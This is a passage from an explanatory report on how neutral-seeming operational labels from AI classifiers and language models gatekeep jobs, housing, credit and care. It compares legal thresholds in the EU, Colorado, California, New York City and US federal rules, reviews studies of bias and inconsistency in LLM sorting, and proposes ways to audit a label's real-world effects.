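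The classification rules don't apply yet, because the same regulation moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, and that the Commission's delay in delivering the guidelines helped the postponement pass faster. Systems already on the market by the new date stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives private companies a reason to avoid significant changes to their old ranking tools.

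### Whether the output changed the result

Of these thresholds, Colorado's is closest to the label effect. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Its Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, conceded that the first version "was pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

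The new law covers software that companies use to "materially influence" a consequential decision in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the software's output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than trivial, and must affect the outcome, which it can do by ranking, scoring or classifying people. ZwillGen points out that software doesn't qualify just because it could have affected the outcome. The 16 points that Dana lost for being rated "good" instead of "strong" would surely be enough, but a fall from 90% to 89% might not be.

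Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts "narrow procedural tasks", much as the EU does, but adds conditions about predictions, inferences and influence on the decision. It also exempts tools that organise information for a human reviewer without producing a score, ranking or similar inference that sways the outcome. Spam filtering is exempt too, so the filter that blocked résumés containing "cum laude" would probably fall outside the law, even though it ended some applicants' chances of a job.

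Colorado's law may well cover the lender's label, because lending is a covered area and the label determines whether Lena can get different payment terms. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the law also covers prices and other terms that are likely to "materially limit, delay, effectively deny" access to a covered service. Legislators thus accepted that a delay can have the same effect as a refusal, although the wording is about terms and may not extend to an ordinary slow queue. The lender could argue that it only answered a support message and made no decision about a loan. The attorney general must write detailed rules before the law takes effect, and they may settle such points.

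If Lena is covered, she gets a disclosure, a right to correct wrong information after an adverse decision, and in some cases a human review. A lender that thinks it only answered a message may not realise it owes her any of this. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so she couldn't sue under it herself. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the replacement also dropped the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so the law no longer requires the lender to prevent its label from falling mainly on one group.

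### Whether a person was involved

In California, whether sorting counts as deciding depends on how the company's staff review the output. Privacy regulations that the state approved in September 2025 cover technology that companies use to replace or "substantially replace human decisionmaking" in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses must comply with the main duties from January 2027. Human review takes a system outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

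Colorado has no such automatic exclusion. ZwillGen suggests a company might still argue that a label had no material influence if someone reviewed every output alongside the underlying information and reached an independent judgement.

California's rule gives companies a reason to hire real reviewers, but it depends on those reviewers thinking for themselves. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, people who could see every résumé still followed a biased recommendation most of the time. The rule should work better for people whose cases nobody opens. Dana's recruiter reviewed 40 applicants, and the hospital would struggle to claim that she also reviewed the 150 whose profiles she never looked at. Nobody reviewed Lena's message either, so the lender's best defence would be that postponing a payment isn't a decision to provide or deny a lending service.

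### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies only to hiring and promotion, so it can't help Lena. It covers tools that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that uses a covered tool has to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool's use.

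Few employers seem to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers about half a year after the city began enforcing the law in July 2023. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such tool, and others may have concluded that a recruiter's opinion counted for at least as much as the software's score. The investigators couldn't tell which, because an employer that decides the law doesn't cover it doesn't have to tell anyone.

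New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but this is poor evidence that applicants were content, because people who hear nothing after applying for a job rarely know that software scored them.

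Dana's case shows how much the city's definition leaves to the employer. The hospital could say that the recruiter's reading of each profile counts for more than the match label. That would be true for the 40 people whose profiles the recruiter read, but only the label counted for everyone below them.

### The government's own software

The federal "high-impact" test covers only AI that federal agencies use. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards such as testing before use, impact assessments and a way to appeal.

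Suppose a federal benefits office used the lender's classifier. The office could argue that the "self-service" label is the principal basis for choosing a channel and that no one loses a benefit because of it. But the test covers actions as well as decisions, and if people need a human agent to complete a claim, sending them to a chatbot determines whether they get any money. The office makes the first judgement about whether the test is met, so it has some of the same discretion as an EU provider.

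The table applies each test to Lena's lender, and then to a phone company that uses the same software on its helpline.

| Rule | Words that set the threshold | Lena's lender | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | "draws strongly" | Probably covered | Only if the effect is serious |
| EU AI Act | Purpose on the Annex III list | Probably not | No |
| Colorado | "materially influence" | Probably covered | No |
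| California | "substantially replace" | Possibly covered | No |
| New York City | "substantially assist or replace" | No | No |
| Federal agencies | "principal basis" | No | No |

As the last column shows, customers like Tom, whose broken phone line lowered his value score, have very little protection. Most of these rules cover only certain services, and ordinary customer support isn't one of them, even when the label has a large effect.

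### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A disparate impact claim doesn't depend on whether a label is a decision or whether anyone intended to discriminate, so it suits operational labels well. The plaintiff may still have to prove that the practice directly caused her loss, as in CoreLogic's case.

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", arguing that the doctrine pushes employers and others to consider race to avoid being sued. Companies do face that pressure if adjusting their results is cheaper than defending their methods. But the law also lets a company defend a practice it legitimately needs.

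The order couldn't repeal laws that Congress had passed, so its effects differ by field:

- **Employment.** The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission closed its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991. *Mobley* is a private lawsuit, and its age claim rests on a different law whose application to job applicants Workday disputes.
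- **Housing.** The housing department's proposal of January 2026 would remove its regulations, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows these claims. Homeowners such as Jacqueline Huskey can therefore continue to bring them.
- **Credit.** Although the consumer bureau dropped disparate impact in April 2026, mortgage borrowers can still turn to the Fair Housing Act. Lena's loan has nothing to do with a home, so she would have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the bureau has misread the federal credit law.
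- **Federally funded services.** In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on race discrimination by organisations that it funds. Here the loss is greater, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under rules of this type.

Some states have moved the other way, so a person's protection now depends more on where she lives. New Jersey has its own disparate impact rules, and since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

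Private claims are also a poor substitute for an agency's power to demand records. The plaintiffs suing Workday and State Farm have spent years trying to get theirs. Public information has shrunk as well. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) says that the housing and justice departments refused to share their complaint data with it for the first time since the series began in 1996. Private groups and the Justice Department together handled 20,805 housing complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. The Alliance has an interest in the matter because it represents groups that lost federal money, but it is probably right that the drop doesn't show less discrimination, since funding cuts had forced some of the groups that take complaints to close temporarily and most to reduce their services.

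### The reward for calling a tool preparatory

A provider with a system on the EU's list can avoid most of the Act's duties by concluding that the system only does preparatory work for someone else's decision. The provider makes that judgement itself, so it has an incentive to choose names and descriptions that play down the system's role.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to counter this by considering everything the provider publishes. Under the guidelines, a line in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses doesn't help a provider whose examples or marketing promote them. The judge in the CoreLogic trial gave little weight to a sales document that promised landlords a leasing decision, but under the EU's approach such a document would help define the product's purpose.

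Vendors also have a reason not to play down their software's role too much. Employers and landlords pay for software that saves their staff from making decisions, and a product that barely affects those decisions is hard to sell.

Companies may instead change the product in ways that don't necessarily help the people it sorts. In Colorado, a vendor could replace a score with a written summary that leads staff to the same conclusion, then argue about whether the summary contains an inference. In New York, an employer could give the score less weight than the interview but never interview applicants with low scores.

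The case for exemptions is nevertheless strong. The passage from the Act's preamble that Mishcon de Reya quotes mentions tools for indexing, searching and translating documents. An office might use dozens of these, and writing a risk assessment for each would take time away from the few tools that matter. Costs can also affect where companies operate. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that many in the technology industry expected the 2024 law to drive companies away from the state, though they had an interest in saying so.

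Regulators also have limited capacity. Suppose companies register 2,000 systems, 40 of which are gatekeepers, and inspectors have time to examine 100. If they choose at random, they will find about two gatekeepers. If an exemption removes 1,800 harmless tools from the list, they will find about 20. Now suppose the makers of half the gatekeepers describe their systems as minor tools and claim the exemption too. The inspectors will then choose from 180 systems and find about 11 gatekeepers, still far more than two. But they will never examine the 20 exempt gatekeepers unless they set aside time for a random sample of exempt systems. The EU's database gives them a list to sample from, while New York City has no such list because employers that consider themselves outside its law don't register anywhere.

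Sampling doesn't solve the problem of labels whose effects change after the sale. An EU provider classifies its system by its purpose before putting it on the market. Suppose Lena's lender had at first kept a phone line open for anyone the chatbot couldn't help. The "self-service" label would have delayed her by ten minutes. When the lender closed the line to save money, the label became a gatekeeper, although the software and its stated purpose stayed the same. Colorado's test could cover the change because it depends on whether the output affects the outcome, but somebody would have to apply it again after the line closed.

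## What do language models do when asked only to sort?

A developer had to build each of the scores and filters in earlier sections for one job. With a language model, an office can describe its categories in a few sentences, paste in a case and ask for a label, then change the categories the same afternoon. Offices that could never have paid for a scoring model can now sort cases this way, but they can also easily start using labels that nobody has tested. Most of the experiments below are paired tests.

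### Ranking families two at a time

Like people, language models have trouble ranking hundreds of cases at once, because the models' answers change with the order and length of the list. One remedy is to show the model two cases at a time, ask which should come first, and combine the answers into a ranking.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, checked how consistent language models' rankings are. They used VI-SPDAT questionnaire answers from 1,584 households seeking homeless services in St. Louis, and the records of 500 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Because the data were sensitive, they ran three small open models, all from 2024 or early 2025, on their own hardware.

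A judge can contradict itself within a single run by putting family A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No ranking can respect all three answers. Statisticians summarise these circular trios with the coefficient of consistency,

ζ = 1 − T/Tmax,

where T is the number of circular trios and Tmax is the most that a pool of that size allows. A judge who never contradicts itself scores 1. One that flips a coin for every pair scores about 0, with a quarter of all trios circular.

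A judge can also rank the same items differently the second time. Kendall's τ compares the two rankings by taking the share of pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. The table converts the study's results on both measures into percentages.

| Model | Families: circular trios | Families: pairs that changed order | Patients: circular trios | Patients: pairs that changed order |
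|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 4.6% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Coin flips | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

All three models did far better than chance. But with Llama, each family switched order with an average of 42 of the other 697 families from one run to the next. A family near the capacity cutoff could gain or lose a home this way with no change in its circumstances. The study did not test caseworkers or nurses on the same comparisons, so people might be no more consistent.

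Each run compared a random 40% of the pairs, and rankings became more stable when each person appeared in more comparisons, so more computing would fix part of the problem. More comparisons don't remove the contradictions, but an office can estimate how common they are with little computing, since 30 typical cases make only 435 pairs. Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of circular trios stayed steady as they sampled more people. Random samples from one pool have the same expected share whoever the judge is, so this isn't the sign they took it for, that the models' errors don't cluster among near-equal cases.

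The set-up also shows how easily a judgment about a household can turn into a decision about who gets housing. The prompt asked which household was "more vulnerable", meaning more likely to need homeless services again within two years even after getting help. The model's verdict sometimes contradicted its explanation, so the researchers had a second model read the reply and extract the decision. They instructed the second model to write that one household "is selected for Transitional Housing". This does no harm in an experiment, but an office that copied the prompts would record an answer about vulnerability as a decision about housing.

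A consistent ranking can also be wrong. Sorting families alphabetically would score perfectly on both measures, and so would a model that always put one racial group last.

### Which applicants do models favour?

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), Chupilkin looked for consistent differences in how 18 models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5, rated different groups. Each model rated fictional applicants from 0 to 100 for a loan, a final job interview and a one-bedroom flat. In the rental task, every applicant earned $60,000 a year, had a credit score of 680 and had missed no rent in five years. The only sentence that varied gave the applicant's age group, race, gender, type of citizenship (Western or not) and education, which made 32 profiles. Each model rated each profile ten times per task, for 17,280 ratings in all.

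White men without degrees got the lowest average rating in all three tasks, and Black women with degrees got the highest. The gap was 2.94 points for loans, 3.66 for interviews and 3.56 for flats. The separate effects of race, gender and education add up to nearly the same gaps, so the results show little of the special penalty for white men without degrees that the title might suggest. For flats, being Black added 1.62 points, being a woman 0.72 and having a degree 1.22, for a total of 3.56. For interviews, the degree accounts for more than half of the gap, and some employers would defend preferring candidates who have one.

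Whether a few points matter depends on how people use the rating. A landlord who accepts anyone above 80 would treat the average applicants from both groups the same. But a landlord who offers the flat to the highest-rated of several good applicants could be choosing by race and gender without knowing it.

Human employers have tended to favour White applicants, and in a large field experiment American employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted that experiment for language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs, identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to phone them. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names, like the employers, by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly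 favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. In a similar comparison, GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured men.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train out the old bias overcorrected at first but no longer do, since GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender. That is plausible, but only one of the models they tested predates 2024, and comparing models' answers can't show what changed in their training.

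In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries instead of deciding on callbacks. Each model read 2,484 résumés in 12 versions, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. Men again fared better, with every model in both roles estimating an average salary 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

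The findings probably conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. A salary estimate is partly a forecast of what the market pays, and because women earn less on average, an accurate forecast could reproduce that gap. A callback decision is a judgment about what the employer should do. The studies also used different cues. Gao and colleagues changed only names, while Keita and colleagues also described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés otherwise identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior expert. Chupilkin stated race and gender outright, which may lead a model trained to avoid discrimination to overcompensate.

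Some newer models show almost no gap on some tasks. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) had two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5 pick apartments for renters from pools of 120 New York listings, so the models were sorting apartments rather than applicants. Changing cues to the renter's identity made no detectable difference in 47 of 48 comparisons, and the exception slightly favoured renters with housing vouchers.

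The models' picks were often poor. For 39% of them, the same pool held another apartment that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. When Lo showed the models only suitable listings, the cheapest one appeared in 94% of answers with ten listings and 54% with eighty. An office that pastes eighty applicants into a prompt may also get poor picks, even if the model treats every group alike.

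### The same résumé under another name

An average gap leaves out differences that cancel out. In the callback test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by only three percentage points, but in 15% of pairs the name determined which of the two candidates got a callback. In many of those pairs, the candidate with the White name got it. Only the three-point gap would count towards disparate impact.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, studied this fragility in a two-step process that some employers use. First, an embedding model turns the job advert and each résumé into a list of numbers, and software ranks the résumés by how close their numbers are to the advert's. A language model then summarises the top few for a recruiter. The researchers tested four embedding models and six language models, mostly from 2024.

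When researchers changed the first name on a top-five résumé to one associated with another race or gender, the résumé fell out of the top five 46% of the time. Swapping one White woman's name for another's had a similar effect, so much of the drop reflects sensitivity to any name change. With one embedding model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73% of top-five résumés. An applicant like Dana, whose two-column résumé confused the parser, could lose her place over a formatting difference no recruiter would notice.

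The main results come from 525 résumés that another model had written. Many were for technical jobs and were so similar that a tiny change in score could move one several places. The average exclusion rate across different list lengths was 32% for these résumés and about 25% for more varied ones from a public collection. One embedding model most often favoured White men and another White women, so an employer that switched suppliers could change which group its screening favoured without knowing it.

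The summaries changed less. Seshadri and colleagues ran statistical tests on features such as tone and reading ease, and found differences by race in up to 20% of the tests and by gender in at most 3%. They warn that 20% of shortlisted candidates could get a less favourable description, but this overstates the result because the 20% is a share of tests, not candidates.

### How a patient writes

Changes in wording matter most when they are typical of certain people. Someone who is frightened or writing in a second language may send a clinic a message with many typos or emotional language.

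In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in such ways without changing the clinical facts. According to Medical Economics, the four models they tested, including GPT-4, became 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage at home. "Self-manage" works in a clinic much as "self-service" did at Lena's lender.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compared how five models and ten doctors judged whether a patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three doctors who had read the original message. GPT-4o matched it 91.7% of the time, and the ten doctors matched it 90.5% of the time. When the message had a more emotional tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5's by 16.

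A rewritten message might hint at a different illness, so the researchers also analyzed separately the cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same. Across changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points, and two other models' accuracy fell by 13 and 14 points. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, partly because the researchers had selected cases where the doctors' view was stable.

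The two studies found errors in different directions. In the newer one, the models recommended too much care, and more so when the messages changed. The studies used different models and messages, and none of the models is current, so a clinic can't tell from these results which error to expect. Recommending too much care isn't necessarily safer, because unnecessary appointments lengthen the queue for everyone with a low priority.

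### What else is in the prompt

An employer worried about bias can tell the model to ignore race and gender, and this works in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the instruction stopped working when they made the prompt more like a real employer's. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models on résumés that differed only in cues to race or gender.

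With a plain prompt and an instruction against bias, the gaps between groups were close to zero. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and text from its careers page, the three commercial models chose Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Across all the variations, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female applicants. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

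The researchers did not establish why this happens. The 10% rule may have an effect because a bias changes the outcome only for people near the cutoff. Suppose a model's scores for 100 applicants run evenly from 50 to 99, two people on each score, and it adds two points if their names suggest one group. If everyone above 40 gets an interview, all 100 get one under either set of names, and a test would show no difference. With a cutoff of 90, 24 applicants get interviews under the favoured names and 20 under the others. A test with a low cutoff could pass a model that discriminates when places are scarce. This wouldn't explain the effect of the careers page, though.

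The experiment was still simpler than real hiring, since it usually left out a detailed job description. The researchers also had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the 10% rule because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

An office may also show a model how staff decided similar cases in the past. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this on current models. On a set of invented policies, the past outcomes shifted Claude Haiku 5.5's approval rate by 31 percentage points. Past outcomes also swayed Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and an added instruction reduced the effect without removing it. The study detected no average effect in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, though an average can hide opposite shifts. In one version of the test, past approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

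Offices often want a model to follow precedent, since similar people should get similar answers. But if staff were too strict in the past, a model that follows their old files can be too strict with new applicants. This only requires the office to paste in its records, whereas the visa office's feedback loop needed new ratings each year.

### Why a model can pass the direct question

A recent chatbot will almost certainly deny that Black tenants are less reliable than White ones, but we can infer little from that about how it would rank them. Keita and colleagues summarise Bai and colleagues' *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) as finding that models that pass explicit tests still show stereotype biases when they compare two candidates.

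Developers have trained models to answer well when asked directly about a group. A request to sort people doesn't ask for an opinion about any group, but the model must still put one of two similar people first, and an association too weak to appear in a statement can decide the order. The cue can also be indirect. Chupilkin cites research in which models described Black people favourably when race was explicit but made adverse judgements about text in African American English.

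The views a model applies can differ from those it states in an unexpected direction. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, the models favored Black candidates over white ones, so questioning them about prejudice against Black people would have tested for the wrong bias.

Reading a model's explanation doesn't reliably reveal bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the cue to race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

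The researchers found better evidence inside the open models. They recorded a model's internal activity while it read texts about Black people and texts about White people, and took the difference between the two averages as a "race direction". When the model read a new résumé, they shifted its activity to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The race and gender gaps usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. This also worked when the only cue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it. The correction lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer that rents a commercial model can't normally make this correction, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

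### Does stating the consequence change the label?

Lena's lender could add a sentence to its prompt saying that customers labelled "self-service" cannot reach a person. No published study seems to have tested directly whether such a sentence changes how a model sorts people. The nearest evidence is about models that grade other models' answers. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that these models generally became more lenient when the prompt mentioned consequences for the model being graded. The 10% rule in the hiring experiment indicated that places were scarce, but it also set a stricter standard, so it can't isolate the effect of stating what a label does.

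For the graders, leniency was a mistake, since the content of an answer doesn't depend on what happens to its author. A routing label is different because the best choice depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a customer needs an agent. Suppose an unnecessary conversation costs $5 of staff time, and keeping a customer from an agent she needs costs L dollars. The model should choose "agent" when

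p × L > (1 − p) × 5, which is the same as p > 5/(L + 5).

If a customer wrongly sent to self-service can easily ring the next day, the mistake might cost her $5, and the model should choose "agent" when the chance that she needs one is above 50%. If the label is final and a missed payment costs her $95, the threshold falls to 5%. A message with a 20% chance of needing an agent should therefore be labelled "self-service" when she can ring back and "agent" when the label is final. A model given only the message and the label names has no way to determine which threshold applies.

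The sentence would help less at an office that can't hire more agents. If the model labels more messages "agent", the agents' queue grows, and some of those customers may still get no answer in time. The model would then need to put the people with the most to lose first, instead of making it easier for everyone to reach an agent.

The lender could test the sentence by running the same thousand messages with and without it. It should also run the original prompt twice, because some labels may change even when the prompt doesn't. If adding the sentence changed no more labels than rerunning the original prompt, the model would not be using information it needs. If the sentence helped customers who write calmly more than equally desperate customers who write angrily, it would create a new inequality.

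## How should an evaluation find the consequences of a neutral label?

Lena's lender could test whether its model takes consequences into account by running a thousand messages with and without an extra sentence. The test wouldn't show what happened to the customers afterwards, because that depends on what the lender's staff and software do with each label, and on how busy they are. A model's developer tests it before release, when no lender's staff or software are using its labels yet.

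### What developers test before release

Developers describe these tests in a system card, a document released with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has three tests in its section on bias and integrity. One tested political even-handedness by giving the model 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides and checking whether both sides got help of similar quality. Another, on elections, gave it 300 requests that broke Anthropic's rules and 300 that didn't.

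The third test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, comes closest to sorting people. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful. The ambiguous version gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version includes the fact that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some names. Mythos 5.1 scored 100% on the ambiguous questions and 89.9% on the others, and its mistakes leaned only slightly away from stereotypes.

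That is a good result for a chatbot, but a router has no "unknown" label and has to send each customer either to an agent or to the help pages. A model can get a perfect score on the ambiguous questions by answering "unknown", so we learn little from that score about how it chooses when "unknown" isn't an option.

The headings in the first nine sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) don't mention bias or fairness, though OpenAI may still test for them. The main safety tests check whether the model's answers and actions break OpenAI's safety policies, for example when a request is harmful or the user is under 18. Labelling a message about a late payment doesn't obviously break any of these policies. The alignment tests check, among other things, whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users, and a model that sent Lena to the help pages as instructed would do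 both.

Developers also set rules for their customers. Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits some uses and sets requirements for "high-risk and other specific scenarios". Requirements like these work only if the customer recognises a use as high-risk. A bank's credit team would probably check whether they apply, but a programmer asked to "route incoming messages" might not, even if the messages come from borrowers who are about to miss a payment.

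The developer's results may not hold under a customer's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the Anthropic model responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the one used on Anthropic's website. Anthropic ran the question-answering benchmark without a system prompt, but a lender or employer writes its own. In the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, adding a real company's details to the prompt brought back a bias that had nearly vanished.

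### The same score gap with fewer places

Even a test on the right task can miss the problem if it reports only the difference in average scores between two groups. For example, an office might get 500 applicants from each of two groups. Scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 10, but the average is 50 in one group and 48 in the other. The office serves the highest scorers first until it runs out of places.

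| Places | Cutoff score | Higher-scoring group served | Lower-scoring group served | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 655 | 45 | 69.1% | 61.8% | 89% |
| 185 | 58 | 21.2% | 15.9% | 75% |
| 56 | 65 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 67% |

The gap in average scores is two points in every row. But a bell curve thins out quickly near the top, so a two-point shift removes a larger share of the people above a high cutoff than above a low one. A long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. By that rule, the same software scoring the same people would pass in the first row and fail in the other two.

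The difference in percentage points instead falls, from 7.4 in the first row to 2.2 in the last, because hardly anyone from either group gets a place when there are only 56. A vendor could therefore choose whichever measure makes its product look better. An auditor should report both groups' rates and the number of places.

### Do common bias metrics predict who gets chosen?

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *The Mismeasure of Man and Models*, tested whether common bias metrics predict differences in selection. They had ten language models, all now old, score résumés for four kinds of job. In each round, they selected the highest scorer from eight candidates, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They then compared the metrics with the gaps in how often each group was selected.

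The average score gap barely predicted the selection gap. The correlation between them was 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one case, Llama 2 gave Black and Hispanic men higher average scores than White men. But when the top two candidates in each round were selected, White men's selection rate was 7 percentage points higher than Black men's and 3 points higher than Hispanic men's.

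A group's average score can improve without helping its members, because the average includes people who were never in contention. If a model raises one group's scores from 10 to 30 while another group holds all the scores above 80, the first group's average improves but its members still get nothing.

The researchers propose a different measure, the Rank-Allocational-Based Bias Index, or RABBI. It takes every possible pair of one person from group A and one from group B, and computes

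RABBI = share of pairs in which A scores higher − share of pairs in which B scores higher.

Zero means neither group tends to outrank the other, and 1 means everyone in A outranks everyone in B. RABBI's correlation with the selection gap was 0.86. The average gap did much better in the study's other task, grading essays, where its correlation was 0.89 and RABBI's was 0.94. The average gap also did well on résumés when the models compared candidates two at a time instead of scoring them one by one. So the average gap sometimes works, but an office can't tell in advance when it will.

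The design of the résumé test somewhat favored RABBI. With one candidate per group in each round, winning a place is close to winning a series of contests between random pairs, which RABBI counts. A real employer usually has one large pool and a high cutoff. In the bell-curve example, RABBI is about 0.11 in all three rows, so it is no better than the average gap at predicting the ratio's fall from 89% to 67%. An office that knows roughly how many places it has can skip the index, rank a realistic pool of cases, cut the list at that number and count the cases from each group above the cutoff.

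### From the label to what happens next

There seems to be no published start-to-finish procedure for finding the effects of an operational label. The steps below combine methods that researchers have used separately, many in cases that earlier sections describe.

The first step is to trace each label to the action it triggers. For each label, someone at the office picks 20 recent cases at random and follows each one through the records until the person gets what they came for or the records end. They write down who or what read the label, what happened next, and whether the person was told. At the lender, a typical entry for "self-service" might read "Chatbot sent an article, customer didn't reply, case closed automatically after seven days."

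An evaluation should follow real cases instead of the process diagram. On paper, WinnResidential's tenant screening included someone checking the records, but the property manager who received Mikhail Arroyo's result couldn't open them.

A large organisation may have too many classifiers to audit each one in full, but most need only this first step, which takes a few hours. If all 20 people with a given label got an answer in reasonable time, the office can record that and stop there. If some cases ended without anyone acting on them, it should investigate further. When one case in 20 goes unanswered, a sample of 20 will include no such case 36% of the time, so the office should use a larger sample for labels that affect people's homes, income or health.

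### Measuring the label effect

Once the office knows what a label triggers, it can measure how much the label changes a person's chance of service. The most reliable method is to assign the label at random near the threshold. Suppose the lender's software scores each message from 0 to 100 and sends those at 60 or above to an agent. For a month, the lender could choose the label at random for messages scoring between 57 and 63. The two groups of customers will be alike on average except for the label, so if there is a large difference in how many get their payment postponed, the label caused it.

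Such a test can be small if the label is a gatekeeper. The lender needs about 93 customers with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% would take nearly 15,000 with each. A small test can therefore find the most harmful labels quickly, but it can't prove that a label is harmless.

An evaluation can also leave the labels unchanged and randomise whether staff see them. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, whether to release people who had just been arrested. The judges received the Public Safety Assessment for about half of the defendants, chosen at random. This assessment scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence, and recommends what to do.

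The trial covered 9,855 cases. Among defendants whom the assessment recommended releasing without bail, the published figures imply that judges released about 20% when they couldn't see the recommendation and 28% when they could. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation and usually did, but showing it to them still raised a defendant's chance of release by about eight percentage points.

An office that won't randomise can compare people just above and just below the threshold, as Perdomo and colleagues did with Wisconsin's dropout labels. This uses data that already exist, but the two groups may not be comparable if staff can adjust scores. If agents add two points for customers they like, the group just above the threshold will include more of those customers.

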